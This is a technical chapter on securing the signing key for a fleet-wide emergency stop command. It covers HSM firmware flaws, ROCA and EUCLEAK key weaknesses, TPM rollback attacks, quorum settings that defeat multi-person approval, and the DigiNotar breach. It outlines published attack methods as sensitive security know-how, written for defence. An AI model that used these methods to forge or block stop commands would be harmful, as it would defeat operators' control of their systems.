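Bédrune and Campana assumed that an attacker had taken over the signing host and could send requests to the module, but knew none of its PINs. The module was a plug-in card certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 3. They wrote a fuzzing program, which altered valid commands at random and recorded which ones crashed the module. The program found 14 separate flaws.

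In one of these, a program could change an attribute to a short piece of text while declaring a length of 120 bytes. The module didn't check the declared length against the real one, so it filled the remaining space with whatever lay next in its memory, which the program could then read back. This memory can include keys that the module has failed to erase, and Bédrune and Campana also found administrators' PINs in readable form.

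A more serious flaw required no login at all. The module allowed a program to save an unfinished hash computation and resume it later. One byte of the saved data identified the hash function, and the module didn't check whether anybody had changed it. By changing that byte, Bédrune and Campana made the module treat the data as a different kind of object, which let them write into its memory and eventually run their own code. They then:

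1. altered the PIN check so that any password worked for the administrator;
2. logged in and installed a program of their own;
3. copied the module's encrypted storage, together with the key that encrypted it;
4. decrypted every secret on another computer.

One key encrypted the secrets of all the module's users and did not depend on anyone's PIN, so a stop key in its own partition would have been no safer than any other key. Settings such as "non-extractable" would not have helped either, because the firmware enforces them and the attackers controlled the firmware. This failure is much worse than the command-sequence attacks described earlier, which careful settings can prevent.

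The update mechanism had a flaw too. The module was supposed to check new firmware against the maker's certificate, which had an attribute that no user could set. The update command did not check for that attribute, so an administrator could sign any firmware and present their own certificate in place of the maker's. According to Ledger's English summary, *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019), the researchers installed a backdoor that survived a full firmware update. They also altered the random-number generator so that new keys would be predictable.

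The maker fixed all the reported flaws quickly, and the researchers checked the corrected firmware before its release. But the repair to the update mechanism was only partial, because an attacker could still reinstall an older version without the fix. Neither account names the maker. Surdhar, writing for a competitor, says that Thales/Gemalto had disclosed working with Ledger and had fixed its vulnerable products. He argues that the attack would fail on Entrust's modules, partly because their PKCS#11 library runs on the host, where a memory error can't expose the module's memory. The weaknesses that Google reported in 2025 don't contradict him, because they were in the appliance around the module.

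Bédrune and Campana also showed how an owner can reduce the danger without waiting for the manufacturer's fix. They loaded the module with a filter that redirected PKCS#11 functions to stricter versions, which blocked most of the flaws they had found. For a stop key, such a filter could block almost every request except signing. It cannot protect the code that decodes a request before it reaches the filter.

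An update is enough for a flaw of this kind if nobody has already exploited it. The operator has to judge that mostly from the history of the signing host, because an intruder who controlled the module could also have altered the module's logs. If an untrusted person may have had access to the host, the safe course is to replace the module and the stop key, which also means installing a new public key in every receiver.

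### Keys that were weak from the start

ROCA, the flaw that let outsiders work out RSA private keys from public ones, was in a key-generation library from the chipmaker Infineon. Researchers announced the flaw in October 2017. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, by Nemec, Sys and colleagues, reports finding the library in identity cards, security tokens and Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), which are small security chips in ordinary computers. Some of the devices were certified under FIPS 140-2.

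Infineon's library constructed each of a key's two secret primes, p and q, in the form

p = k·M + (65537^a mod M),

where M is the product of the first few dozen primes or more (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and so on), and only k and a vary. The method probably saved time, because it never produces a candidate divisible by a small prime. But M is nearly as large as p, so there is little room for k to vary. In a 512-bit key, each 256-bit prime had only 99 bits of randomness.

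The public number N = pq shows the same pattern, because it also leaves a power of 65537 when divided by M. For example, Bernstein and Lange (2017) explain in *Reconstructing ROCA* that dividing an affected N by 11 always leaves 1 or 10, while a properly generated N can leave any remainder from 1 to 10. Repeating this check with many small primes identifies an affected key in microseconds. Nemec and colleagues' test recognized every one of 3 million affected keys and raised no false alarms on a million others.

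To find p, an attacker can guess a and then use Coppersmith's algorithm, which recovers a prime factor once about half of its bits are known. A 2,048-bit key would need about 2^255 guesses, which is too many to try. But M provides far more information than the algorithm needs. Nemec and colleagues replaced M with a carefully chosen divisor, which reduced the work to about 2^34 guesses, each taking a fifth of a second.

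| RSA key length | Worst case on one processor core | Worst-case cost on rented Amazon machines |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1.9 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 bits | 97 days | $76 |
| 2,048 bits | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3,072 bits | 2.8 × 10^25 years | Out of reach |
| 4,096 bits | 1.3 billion years | Out of reach |

On average, an attack needs half these amounts. The work is also easy to split across processors, so a thousand cores would factor a 2,048-bit key in at most 51 days. Nemec and colleagues factored randomly chosen 1,024-bit keys, but for 2,048 bits they ran the attack only on keys they knew could be factored quickly, and extrapolated from those to the rest. The library switched to a larger M just below 4,096 bits, which made 4,096-bit keys easier to attack than 3,072-bit ones.

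$40,000 is not much money for an attacker who wants to halt a whole fleet. Every receiver holds the public key. The attack doesn't involve the module, so it leaves no trace there, and an attestation that the stop key had never been extractable would still be correct.

A firmware update corrects only the keys that a device generates afterwards, so the operator also has to create a new stop key and install its public key in every receiver. This is impossible if the receivers hold a single key in ROM. The published test is free, and the operator can run it on an RSA public key before sending the key to the chip factory. The approvers' smart cards need the same test if they use RSA keys, because the flaw also affected smart cards.

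The operator may also have little time. The researchers announced the flaw two weeks before they published their method, to let people change their keys. Bernstein and Lange worked out the main ideas within a day and had working attack software within a week. Estonia, whose national identity cards used the library, began blocking the affected keys on 3 November, 18 days after the announcement.

### Leakage while signing

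In 2024, Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab reported EUCLEAK, another flaw in an Infineon library. To sign with ECDSA, the chip must compute the inverse of a one-time number k, and the time Infineon's code took to do this varied with the numbers involved. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024) describes the result as an electromagnetic side channel, meaning the chip's radio emissions reveal something about the computation. An attacker who learns k from these emissions can then compute the private key.

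Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024) lists the YubiHSM 2 and YubiHSM 2 FIPS hardware security modules with firmware before version 2.4.0 among the affected products. To recover a private key, an attacker needs possession of the module, specialized equipment and a login that permits signing with that key. Yubico rates the flaw moderate, at 4.9 out of 10.

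That rating seems fair for a stop key. Anyone who holds the module and can log in to it can already sign a false stop without laboratory equipment. EUCLEAK also lets a thief copy the key and return the module, so the operator may continue to trust a key that somebody else can use. If the operator has generated their own elliptic-curve attestation key, a thief could copy that too and use it to attest to a stop key made outside the module.

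Yubico doesn't allow firmware updates on its devices because it says updates can introduce new vulnerabilities. A stolen firmware-signing key therefore can't endanger modules already sold, but an older YubiHSM 2 will always have the flaw. Yubico offered no replacement programme. It suggested using RSA or Ed25519 keys instead, which would require a new public key in every receiver.

If an affected module has never left a guarded room, nobody has had the chance to carry out the attack, and its ECDSA key can stay in service until the next planned replacement. The operator should withdraw the key if the module has gone missing for even a day. The need for equipment and skill limits who can carry out the attack, but other specialists have taken up the method. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes work at the security company NCC Group that followed a request to reproduce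 the attack.

### Why a cheaper chip may not be enough

A hardware security module for each of 10,000 servers would be expensive, so an operator might use the servers' TPMs to protect the receiving end. Many TPMs are programs running in a protected part of the main processor rather than separate chips. These firmware TPMs have no secure storage of their own, so they encrypt their records and keep them in a flash memory chip on the motherboard. The encryption prevents a thief from reading the records, but not from replacing them with an older copy.

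Researchers at Technische Universität Berlin used this weakness to guess Windows PINs and presented the work at the ACM CCS 2026 conference. A TPM under Windows locks after 32 wrong PINs, then allows one more guess every ten minutes. Trying all million six-digit PINs at that rate would take 19 years. According to TechRadar's *A 19-year BitLocker PIN crack just became a 20-day job*, the researchers repeatedly restored the old records, which reset the failure count and cut the worst case to 20 days.

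Newer computers try to prevent this with a counter in the flash chip that can only go up. The researchers found two ways around it. They extracted the secret key that authenticates the counter from Winbond chips by briefly disturbing the power supply, which took about a second once they had tuned the attack. AMD's processors never checked that the counter had increased, so a circuit placed between the processor and the flash chip could discard the instruction to increase it and report success. On two AMD desktops without such a counter, the attack needed only an ordinary flash programmer.

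The Berlin team attacked PINs, but a receiver that kept its record of past stop commands in the same memory would have the same weakness. Someone with physical access to the server could restore an old record and replay an old stop command. That would achieve little, since they could also unplug the server. The danger is greater in a lease design, where someone holding a stolen server might restore an old record to reuse an expired lease or bring back a public key that the operator had withdrawn. Petrie's blocks avoid this because they start from zero at every power-on and save no record.

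A TPM on the signing host might protect the credential the host uses to log in to the module. All the Berlin attacks require physical access for hours or weeks, so an operator who notices the host is missing has time to cancel its credential. The researchers also recommend adding at least two digits to the PIN, which raises the longest time an attack could take from 20 days to about six years.

A separate TPM chip does not fully solve the problem either. Nemec and colleagues found ROCA in every Infineon TPM they examined from computers introduced in 2013 or later, and NinjaLab lists all Infineon TPMs that existed in 2024 as affected by EUCLEAK.

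### Deciding whether and when to update

A firmware update can fix a flaw that lets an attacker trigger a false stop, but a failed update can block a real one. The operator's first task is to work out what an attacker would need to exploit the flaw. A flaw like Ledger's, which gives anyone on the signing host full control of the module without a PIN, justifies an update within days. The operator can disconnect the host from other networks while preparing the update. If the room is secure, a flaw that requires possession of the module can wait for the next scheduled maintenance. As with the nShield flaws, the published severity score is only a starting point for deciding how soon to update.

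The module may also lose its certification when it is updated. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified by the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity office, had the flaw and had to be recertified with updated software. An operator with no legal or contractual duty to use certified firmware should usually install the correction for a serious flaw anyway. An operator with such a duty should ask the customer or insurer in advance how long an exception can last.

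The downtime from an update matters less than the risk that the update ruins the module. The module has to at least restart, and approvers may have to log in again. In the earlier invented example, the chance that neither module can sign rises from 1.2% to 5% while one of the two is out of service. That is acceptable for an hour, but if the update ruins the module and a replacement takes three weeks, the higher risk lasts three weeks.

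According to Ledger's summary, writing an invalid firmware image could permanently disable the module. The researchers were writing their own image directly into storage, so the maker's update tool is probably safer, but a power cut during the update might still do harm. The operator should also ask the maker whether the update erases keys and whether the old version can be restored.

With two modules, a cautious update would go like this:

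1. Have the second module sign a test command, and confirm that a receiver accepts it.
2. Check that the backup and the credentials needed to rebuild the first module are at hand, and write down its settings.
3. Update the first module on a protected power supply, while its administrators and approvers are available.
4. Compare the key's attributes, its allowed mechanisms and the number of approvers with the written record.
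5. Send requests that the module should refuse, such as one with too few approvals.
6. Sign a test command with the stop key, and confirm that a receiver accepts it.
7. Leave the second module on the old firmware for a while, then update it in the same way.

How long to wait before updating the second module depends on the flaw. Updating both modules on the same day risks losing both to a fault in the new version, but waiting leaves one module vulnerable, which may be enough for an attacker to cause a false stop. For an urgent flaw, the operator could leave the second module switched on but disconnected from its signing host, with somebody on call to reconnect it. This closes the attacker's route during the wait, but adds a few minutes to a real stop if the first module fails.

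A successful test signature is good evidence that the module can still stop the fleet, but poor evidence that nobody has tampered with it. A backdoor like Ledger's could produce ECDSA signatures that every receiver accepts while choosing values of k that the attacker can predict. The attacker could then calculate the stop key from a signature recorded during a drill. An operator who suspects an earlier intrusion therefore can't rule out a backdoor by updating and testing.

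### Publishing the firmware

Secrecy helped to hide some of these flaws. Nemec and colleagues had neither the source code nor the compiled code of Infineon's library, so they inferred its method from the keys it produced. By then the flaw was at least five years old. Nemec and colleagues criticize certification for awarding extra points when a design is hard for attackers to obtain. Bernstein and Lange say that Infineon's method for generating primes seems never to have had a public review. A cryptographer who saw the formula would probably have noticed that it leaves too few possible primes. Ledger's researchers had an easier start because they could read the compiled firmware of their module, which its maker had signed but not encrypted.

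Publishing the source code lets outsiders look for such mistakes before an attacker finds them. In 2026 Microsoft released the firmware of its Azure Integrated HSM, a security module it builds into its cloud servers, along with an audit. If the firmware of a module holding a stop key were published, outsiders could examine the code that checks approvals, when the module erases a key, and any commands missing from the manual. Knowing about those commands would also improve the automated searches for dangerous command sequences.

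Publishing source code doesn't prove that a module runs it. To verify that, outsiders must be able to compile the source into exactly the file the maker distributes, and the module must be able to attest to the version it has loaded. Even then, the attestation depends on hardware and start-up code that may remain secret. Reading the source might reveal a computation whose duration depends on a secret number, as in EUCLEAK, but only measurements on the finished chip can show how much information it leaks. An audit covers only the version the auditors saw, and the next update may change the code.

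If only the maker can sign firmware, a customer who finds a flaw in the published code still has to wait for the maker to release a correction. Publishing the code also doesn't guarantee that anybody will examine it. Bernstein and Lange point out that an August 2016 paper had already shown that Infineon's keys were visibly non-random, 14 months before the same research group announced the attack.

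## Requiring several people to release a signature, and the settings that undo it

Even a module with flawless firmware will sign a false stop for anyone who satisfies its approval rule. Under the illustrative operator's three-of-five rule, one dishonest employee or one stolen password is not enough to get a signature. But makers use the name "M of N" for several different features, most of which do not control individual signatures.

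### What the approvers are approving

M of N sometimes means dividing a secret into shares for safekeeping. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979. To divide a secret among five people so that any three can rebuild it, the owner chooses a prime number, say 31, and builds a formula from the secret, say 7, and two random numbers, say 3 and 2:

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x² (mod 31)

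The five shares are the values of f at x = 1 to 5, which are 12, 21, 3, 20 and 10. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work out its value at x = 0, which is the secret. The first three holders compute 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 3 = −24, which equals 7 modulo 31. Two holders learn nothing about the secret, because every possible secret fits exactly one such curve through their two points. A real key needs a prime far larger than 31.

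Dividing a stop key in this way protects a stored backup but does not control how anyone uses the key afterwards. Once three holders have rebuilt the key in a module, whoever controls the signing host can have the module sign any number of commands.

M of N can also mean that several people must approve administrative changes. In Google's Single-tenant Cloud HSM, a group of rented modules reserved for one customer, at least two designated approvers must agree to every change to the installation, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud HSM architecture*. This keeps a lone administrator from weakening it. But Google's general access-control system grants permission to use the keys, so a program with that permission can presumably get a stop command signed without an approver.

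A stop key needs a rule that requires several people to approve each signature. It also needs a rule that requires several people to approve administrative changes, because otherwise one administrator could switch off the approval of signatures.

### How four products ask for approval

Entrust's and Thales' modules require a quorum to unlock a key, so every signature needs a quorum only if the key locks again after each one.

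| Product | What the quorum controls | How people approve | Must they be on site? | How long an approval lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrust nShield | Loading the key | Smart cards, with optional passphrases | Not if the owner allows remote use | Until somebody removes the last card, the program disconnects or a time-out expires, depending on the settings |
| Thales Luna | Logging in to a role | USB tokens, with optional PINs | Not with a remote PIN device | Until logout, or much longer with "activation" |
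| AWS CloudHSM | Signing with a particular key, if the owner sets this | Each approver signs a token with a private key | No | The operator should test this |
| Google Single-tenant Cloud HSM | Changes to the installation | Each approver signs a challenge with a private key | No | Irrelevant to signing stop commands |

According to Entrust's *Operator Card Sets (OCS)*, an nShield owner can create a set of up to 64 operator cards and choose how many are needed to load a key. By default, the module removes the key from memory when someone takes the last card out of the reader. With a three-of-five set, two approvers can therefore take their cards home, and the key stays usable while the third card remains in the reader. If the owner makes the set "persistent", the key stays usable even with no card in the reader, for as long as the program that loaded it remains connected. On the front panel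 of a networked unit, the option for remote use also makes the set persistent, so an operator who wants approvers to be able to work from home might switch on persistence unintentionally.

Luna modules can use secret sharing to split a role's login secret among up to 16 USB tokens, according to Thales' *Multifactor Quorum Authentication*. The holders present their tokens to a handheld PIN device that is separate from the signing host, so spyware on the host cannot record their PINs. The module then combines the shares internally. It rejects a share that belongs to another secret and will not count the same share twice, even from a copied token, according to Thales' *MofN Secret Sharing (quorum or multi-person access control)*. The password models have no quorum, and Thales sets the login type at the factory, so a buyer has to choose between tokens and passwords before ordering.

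AWS CloudHSM comes closest to what a stop key needs. *The quorum category in CloudHSM CLI* lists signing among the operations that can require a quorum. The owner sets the number of approvers when creating or importing the key. A separate number applies to managing the key, which includes wrapping it, sharing it with other users and changing its attributes. An example in *Generate a symmetric AES key with CloudHSM CLI* requires two people to use a key and four to manage it. A similar split would suit a stop key, because a few people could stop the fleet quickly but altering the key would require more approvals.

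Several details of the AWS system could cause trouble:

- A key created without the quorum options shows zero for both numbers, as in the example in AWS's *CloudHSM CLI で対称汎用シークレットキーを生成する*. One user can then presumably sign alone.
- The manual gives the minimum number of people who must share a key. For a quorum of three, that minimum is the owner and two others. This would create a three-of-three rule, under which one absent person blocks a stop. The illustrative operator has to share the key with four others to get three of five.
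- Users can't approve anything until somebody has registered their public keys. In a troubleshooting example from AWS, none of the six users listed had a registered key.
- AWS uses the same key pair for approving requests and for two-factor login, so an approver who loses it can do neither.

In Google's service, each approver signs a challenge with a private key created outside Google's cloud. The number of approvals required must be lower than the number of registered keys, according to Google Cloud's *Class QuorumParameters (3.11.0)*, so one missing person cannot block a change. The customer can also revoke Google's access to the modules, but Google Cloud warns that this makes every key in them unavailable. Revocation would therefore block a stop that depends on one of those keys, so the operator should find out exactly who can order the revocation.

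Some makers attach the approval rule to the key itself. Securosys' *Authorization Policy* describes a policy that the owner sets when generating a key. It can name groups of approvers, set a quorum for each, and impose a waiting period before anyone can use the key. A stop key should not have a waiting period, because the time it gives colleagues to object to a false stop also delays a real one.

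Approvals should expire quickly, so that an intruder cannot use a stop command that was approved days earlier but never needed. In one of Thales' cloud key-management services, an approval request lasts up to seven days. That may suit routine administration, but it is too long for an emergency stop.

### Why a session left open defeats the quorum

Programs that sign all day can't wait for three people each time, so Luna modules can store a login. According to Thales' *Activation on Multifactor Quorum-Authenticated Partitions*, after this "activation" every later login needs only a password. If the signing program logs in unattended, that password has to be stored where the program can read it, usually on the signing host.

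Activation normally ends when the module loses power or restarts. A second setting, auto-activation, preserves it through outages of up to two hours. With both settings on, three people might approve the first login in March, and anyone who had or copied the password could then release signatures without further approval until the following winter.

An older Thales manual explains that activation is useful because it can be difficult to gather three or five managers whenever a server restarts. *Initialize a Thales Luna HSM*, a guide from the cryptocurrency company Ripple, tells customers to switch on both settings. Keyfactor, which makes certificate software, tells customers that they must activate a partition before a program can use it. An operator who followed either guide for a stop key could set up a quorum and then run the module with one password.

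An intruder can also block a stop by cancelling activation. The account that uses keys and the account that manages them can each cancel the other's activation. An intruder with either login could do this at the start of an emergency, and the operator would then have to gather three token holders at short notice.

An nShield module with a persistent card set has much the same weakness. Entrust also supplies a program called preload, which loads keys in advance for other programs to use. *Operation*, a chapter of Entrust's nShield security manual, advises against using preload where an attacker might get into the user's account or where a privileged user of the machine is untrustworthy. An operator would most want a quorum in those situations.

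A time-out limits the number of improper signatures but does not prevent the first. If the key stays open for 60 seconds, the illustrative module can sign 60,000 commands. A stop key that signs once a month can stay locked between uses, so it does not need activation, persistence or preloading. However, approvers must then respond every time, which can add minutes to a real stop.

Requiring approval for every signature is impractical with leases, because the module may have to sign thousands of permissions an hour. The operator could keep the lease key in an open session and require a quorum for a separate stop key, so that a thief who misused the lease key could not sign a false stop. Receivers would have to obey a valid stop command even while holding a current lease.

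### How an intruder used DigiNotar's keys

In July 2011 an intruder obtained hundreds of fraudulent certificates from DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that kept its private keys in hardware security modules. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an investigation of the break-in for the Dutch government, found no sign that the intruder had extracted a key. The intruder did not need to extract one to issue the certificates.

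DigiNotar already had a rule that two people must check each request. A certificate normally went through these steps:

1. Two employees approved the customer's request, and their software recorded the approval in a database.
2. Another employee sent the approved request to a certificate server.
3. The server's software automatically had the module sign the certificate.

DigiNotar's module was used only in the last step and did not check whether people had approved the request. By 1 July the intruder had moved through the company's web servers and office network to the network that held the certificate servers. Requests from those servers reached the module without passing through the human checks. The module was kept behind a biometric hand reader and a series of locked doors, which offered no protection against an attack over the network.

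At DigiNotar, an employee had to insert a smart card and enter a PIN to activate a key, after which the software could use it without a person's approval. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that several of the company's certificate authorities were automatically publishing signed lists of revoked certificates. Signing such a list requires an active key, so they concluded that the authorities' keys had been active all the time. They could not establish how, but somebody may have left the cards in the module, or the software may have been able to restart without them. DigiNotar had no record of when anyone had inserted or removed a card.

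On the evening of 10 July the intruder obtained 198 fraudulent certificates from one server in four hours. Investigators eventually identified 531, from two servers. The true number may be higher, because the intruder deleted records and the logs were on the servers the intruder controlled.

The key for one authority, which issued certificates for card payments in shops, probably escaped misuse. The intruder had also taken over its server, but DigiNotar told the investigators that the smart card had been in a vault throughout, and the server's logs showed no activity in that period. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that the intruder could have misused every authority except this one. The comparison suggests that keeping the card in a vault protected the key, but doesn't prove it, because the investigators also found no fraudulent certificates from several authorities whose keys had been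 active.

DigiNotar discovered the fraud on 19 July, when staff repaired an automatic check that compared issued certificates with office records. The check had been out of order while the intruder was signing. DigiNotar revoked the fraudulent certificates it found but missed one for Google's websites. In August, attackers used that certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 IP addresses, nearly all in Iran. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

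Even a working daily check would come too late to prevent a false stop if the intruder used the stop key immediately. DigiNotar had to keep keys activated to sign its revocation lists automatically. A stop key has no such routine work, so it can stay locked, like the key whose card was in the vault.

### What a compromised signing host can obtain

Intruders who control the signing host can use whatever access the host has at that moment. Entrust's security manual states plainly that its nShield security model assumes that users and programs on the host are trustworthy. The approval settings determine how much damage an intruder can do there:

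| State of the stop key | What an intruder on the host needs for a false stop |
|---|---|
| A program has an open session with the key | Control of that program, or of its session |
| The module has activated the role | The password stored on the host |
| Approvers unlock the key for each use | A drill, during which the intruder can submit extra requests |
| Approvers permit one signature but not a specific message | A drill, during which the intruder can substitute a real stop for the test |
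| Approvers sign the exact command, and the module checks it | The cooperation or credentials of enough approvers |

Unless each approval is tied to a specific message, an intruder could use any monthly drill to swap the test command for a real stop. Requiring more approvers would not help, because even five people would all see the same false display.

Each approver needs to read the command on a device that the signing host does not control. The device should show the target, the expiry time and the counter or nonce in plain words, then sign a hash of that exact command. The module should release its signature only if the approvals match the command it received.

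A cloud service may not tie each approval to a specific message. AWS shows an approval token, from an older version of its tools, for a request to manage users. The token lists the operation type (as a number), the key and the user, but has no field for a message. If signing tokens have the same fields, approvers agree to the use of a key without specifying what it may sign. The operator can test this by having approvers sign a token for one harmless message and then submitting a different message with it. The test should also include using a token twice and using one after an hour.

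If the module cannot check the message itself, the operator could load a small program into one that accepts custom code, to verify three approvers' signatures on the command before using the stop key. Ledger's researchers loaded their own filter into a module, so this is feasible on some models, but somebody would have to audit the added code.

Alternatively, the receivers could check the approvals themselves. Each approver would have a private key in a small security token, and every server would hold the five public keys and halt after receiving three valid signatures on the same command. A compromised signing host could not forge the missing approvals. This design removes the dependence on one module, but replacing an approver would require updating 10,000 servers. The design would not suit chips with fixed public keys unless the operator installed spare keys at the factory.

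None of these arrangements prevents an intruder from discarding a properly approved request. The operator needs another way to submit a real stop request, preferably through a second signing host with separate administrators and passwords.

### Settings to inspect

A quorum can look correct in the module's settings while another setting lets somebody avoid it.

| What to look for | How it undoes the quorum | Safer setting |
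|---|---|---|
| Default or initial passwords | The person who set up the account can still log in to it | The new holder changes the password immediately |
| Cards or tokens left inserted | The key stays available after the approvers leave | The holders remove them after each use and record this |
| A partition shared with other programs | Another program's open session can expose the stop key | A separate partition and login for the stop key |
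| Logging switched off | Nobody can tell whether signatures matched approvals | Logs on another system, under different administrators |
| A recovery role with a smaller quorum | A few administrators can replace the approvers | A recovery quorum at least as large as the signing quorum |
| A signing quorum of zero or one | One user can sign | The number of approvers that the written rule requires |

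Initial passwords are a risk on Luna modules because a security officer sets the first password for the account that manages keys. By default, the module requires the new holder to change it before doing anything else, and the operator should confirm that this setting is still on. Weak passwords elsewhere in the network are also a risk. CIO reported that DigiNotar's certificate servers were all on one Windows domain and that the intruder obtained its administrator's login, possibly by guessing a password that wasn't very strong.

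Leaving cards inserted can be part of the design. Entrust's security manual explains how to use a three-of-five card set in several modules at once. After three people load the key into the first module, one card stays there and four remain. Loading the second leaves three, just enough for a third module. Entrust warns that cards left in readers need extra protection. It also describes a simpler method in which a single card is enough to load the key, so no quorum is needed, however many cards exist.

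Sharing a partition can undo a sound decision about activation. Suppose the operator keeps the stop key in the same Luna partition as a key for internal websites. The website program signs all day, so it needs activation, which applies to the login role rather than to a single key. Anyone with the website program's password can then also use the stop key.

The recovery role deserves the closest attention because, on an nShield module, the holders of the administrator cards can replace a set of operator cards and transfer its keys to the new set. If any two administrators can do this, they could move a stop key from a set that requires three of its five cards to one that requires a single card. Making the key non-recoverable prevents this, but losing three of the five cards would then make the key unusable. It is usually better to keep recovery and require at least three administrators, with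 no more than two of them also serving as approvers. After replacing administrator cards, the owner should erase the old ones. Entrust warns that an attacker with the old cards and an old copy of the host's data could still recreate the keys.

HID Global's *Managing HSM Partitions* shows a similar option on Luna modules, where an old firmware version listed a capability for the security officer to reset a partition's PIN. Before relying on a quorum, a buyer should ask the maker who can reset each credential and how many people that takes.

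Somebody, presumably the intruder, switched off logging on one DigiNotar server for eight hours. Luna modules offer a separate auditor role that manages the audit log and cannot access the module's other services.

A quorum on signing also fails if an attacker can use another key with conflicting roles to export the stop key. Staff should therefore check the key's attributes and its approval rule together, ideally by trying to break the rule. After a drill, they should request another signature with no approvals, then with two approvers instead of the required three. Both requests should fail, and a third request with three approvers should succeed.

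### Choosing how many people must approve

A larger quorum makes a false stop less likely and a blocked stop more likely. Suppose the operator can reach each approver in time with a probability of 0.8, and there is a probability of 0.05 that an attacker controls a given approver's credentials or that the approver is dishonest. If everyone's circumstances are independent, the chance that at least M of N approvers are reachable is

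P = Σ C(N, i) × 0.8^i × 0.2^(N−i), for i from M to N,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from N. Replacing 0.8 with 0.05 and 0.2 with 0.95 gives the chance that enough approvers are compromised to misuse the key.

| Rule | Enough approvers reachable | Enough approvers compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 22.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 0.003% |
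| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 0.00003% |
| 3 of 7 | 99.5% | 0.38% |
| 4 of 9 | 99.7% | 0.06% |

Thales advises against requiring only one share or all of them. The choice between two of five and three of five depends on how much harm a failed stop would do compared with misuse. Under the three-of-five rule, a real stop fails for lack of approvers 5.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for two of five, but the chance of misuse is about 2.1 percentage points lower.

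Suppose the 5% chance of compromise covers one year, an attacker who gains enough approvers always causes a false stop, and the chance of needing a real stop that year is 10%. Requiring two of five approvers is then better if a blocked stop would do more than about four times as much harm as a false one. For a fleet that runs hospital software, a false stop may be nearly as harmful as a blocked one, which favours requiring three. For a fleet that trains an experimental model, a false stop may lose only a day's work, which favours requiring two.

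Adding approvers can improve both figures. Three of seven protects better against both failures than two of five, and four of nine protects better than three of five. The extra people need training, credentials and regular checks, and collecting four approvals may take longer than collecting three. But an operator dissatisfied with three of five should consider recruiting two more approvers before lowering the threshold.

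The calculation is optimistic because approvers are often unreachable at the same times. Suppose each approver has a 0.95 probability of being reachable for 16 hours a day and a 0.5 probability for the other eight, at night. The average is still 0.8, but the chance of reaching at least three of the five falls to 83% overall and 50% at night. Choosing approvers in different time zones would help more than choosing five who live near the same office. A failure of the company's phone system could make all of them unreachable, whatever the threshold.

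Compromises can also coincide. If all five approvers receive their login codes through the same company account system, an intruder who takes over that system may control all five, and the 0.12% figure would then be far too low. Approvers should have separate physical tokens, and no single administrator should be able to issue or reset enough of them to meet the quorum.

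## Keeping a module ready for a rare stop

The module may fail to sign even if three approvers respond within minutes. The stop key may be intact and correctly configured, but something it depends on may have failed since its last use. An operator who uses the key once a month or less may not discover the failure until an emergency.

### What can make an intact key unusable

| Cause | What goes wrong | Precaution |
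|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | The module, its power supply or the signing host stops working | A second module and a second host at another site |
| Expired client certificate | The module rejects the signing host's connection | Alarms months ahead, and different expiry dates for each module |
| Lost network route | Requests don't reach the module, or commands don't reach the receivers | Two routes with no shared cable or router |
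| Full log | Some modules refuse commands until somebody empties the log | Automatic collection, with an alarm when the log is half full |
| Cloud identity outage | The signing host or the approvers can't log in | A login that works without the cloud provider |
| Partner out of step | The surviving module lacks the current key, users or approvers | A comparison of both modules after every change |

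A tamper alarm can also lock the module or erase the key, as described earlier.

A networked module and its signing host usually identify each other with certificates. A ten-year certificate may expire long after the person who installed it has left. If staff set up both modules on the same afternoon, both connections may fail on the same day.

The YubiHSM 2 can store 62 log entries. With its "force audit" option on, it refuses further logged commands once the log is full, until software has read out the old entries. If each drill produces four entries, an unattended log has room for fifteen drills. An intruder on the signing host could fill it in seconds with harmless requests. The option therefore preserves evidence of a false stop but makes it more likely that a real stop will be blocked. For a stop key, it seems better to copy the log to another computer continuously and let the module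 keep signing if the copying fails, provided that the module also keeps a signature counter that an intruder can't reset.

Modules can end up with different settings when somebody makes a change while one of them is offline. Suppose the operator replaces an approver's credential while the second module is waiting for a new battery. The second module returns with the old list of credentials, and nobody notices until the first module fails. Only four of the five approvers can then use the second module. Under the earlier assumptions, the chance of reaching three who can approve falls from 94% to 82%.

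### Outages at cloud providers

An operator that rents modules has less to maintain but depends on systems it can't inspect. The outages below affected key-management, module or identity services.

| Date | Service | Duration | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Google Cloud KMS (key management), worldwide | About 3 hours | A faulty policy reached every region |
| 18 July 2025 | Google Cloud HSM and KMS, one US region | 1 h 58 min | A technician disconnected the wrong switch |
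| 20 October 2025 | AWS CloudHSM, northern Virginia | 13 to 16 hours | A defect in software that manages network addresses |
| 3 February 2026 | Microsoft identity tokens, two US regions | About 6 hours | Automatic retries overloaded the service |
| 7 February 2026 | Microsoft Key Vault, western US | Intermittent, within a 20-hour incident | Generator power did not reach the data centre |
| 20 August 2026 | Google Cloud KMS, Oregon | 43 min | Fibre maintenance, then failed rerouting |

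Some customers were interrupted for less time than these durations suggest, because providers list a service as affected when its error rate rises, even if many requests still succeed. IsDown's monitoring page *Is AWS CloudHSM Down?* classes the October 2025 outage as minor for CloudHSM and doesn't specify whether signing failed or only administration did. A 71-minute outage on 7 March 2026 also affected AWS's key-management service, among other services, according to *Increased Error Rates* (2026).

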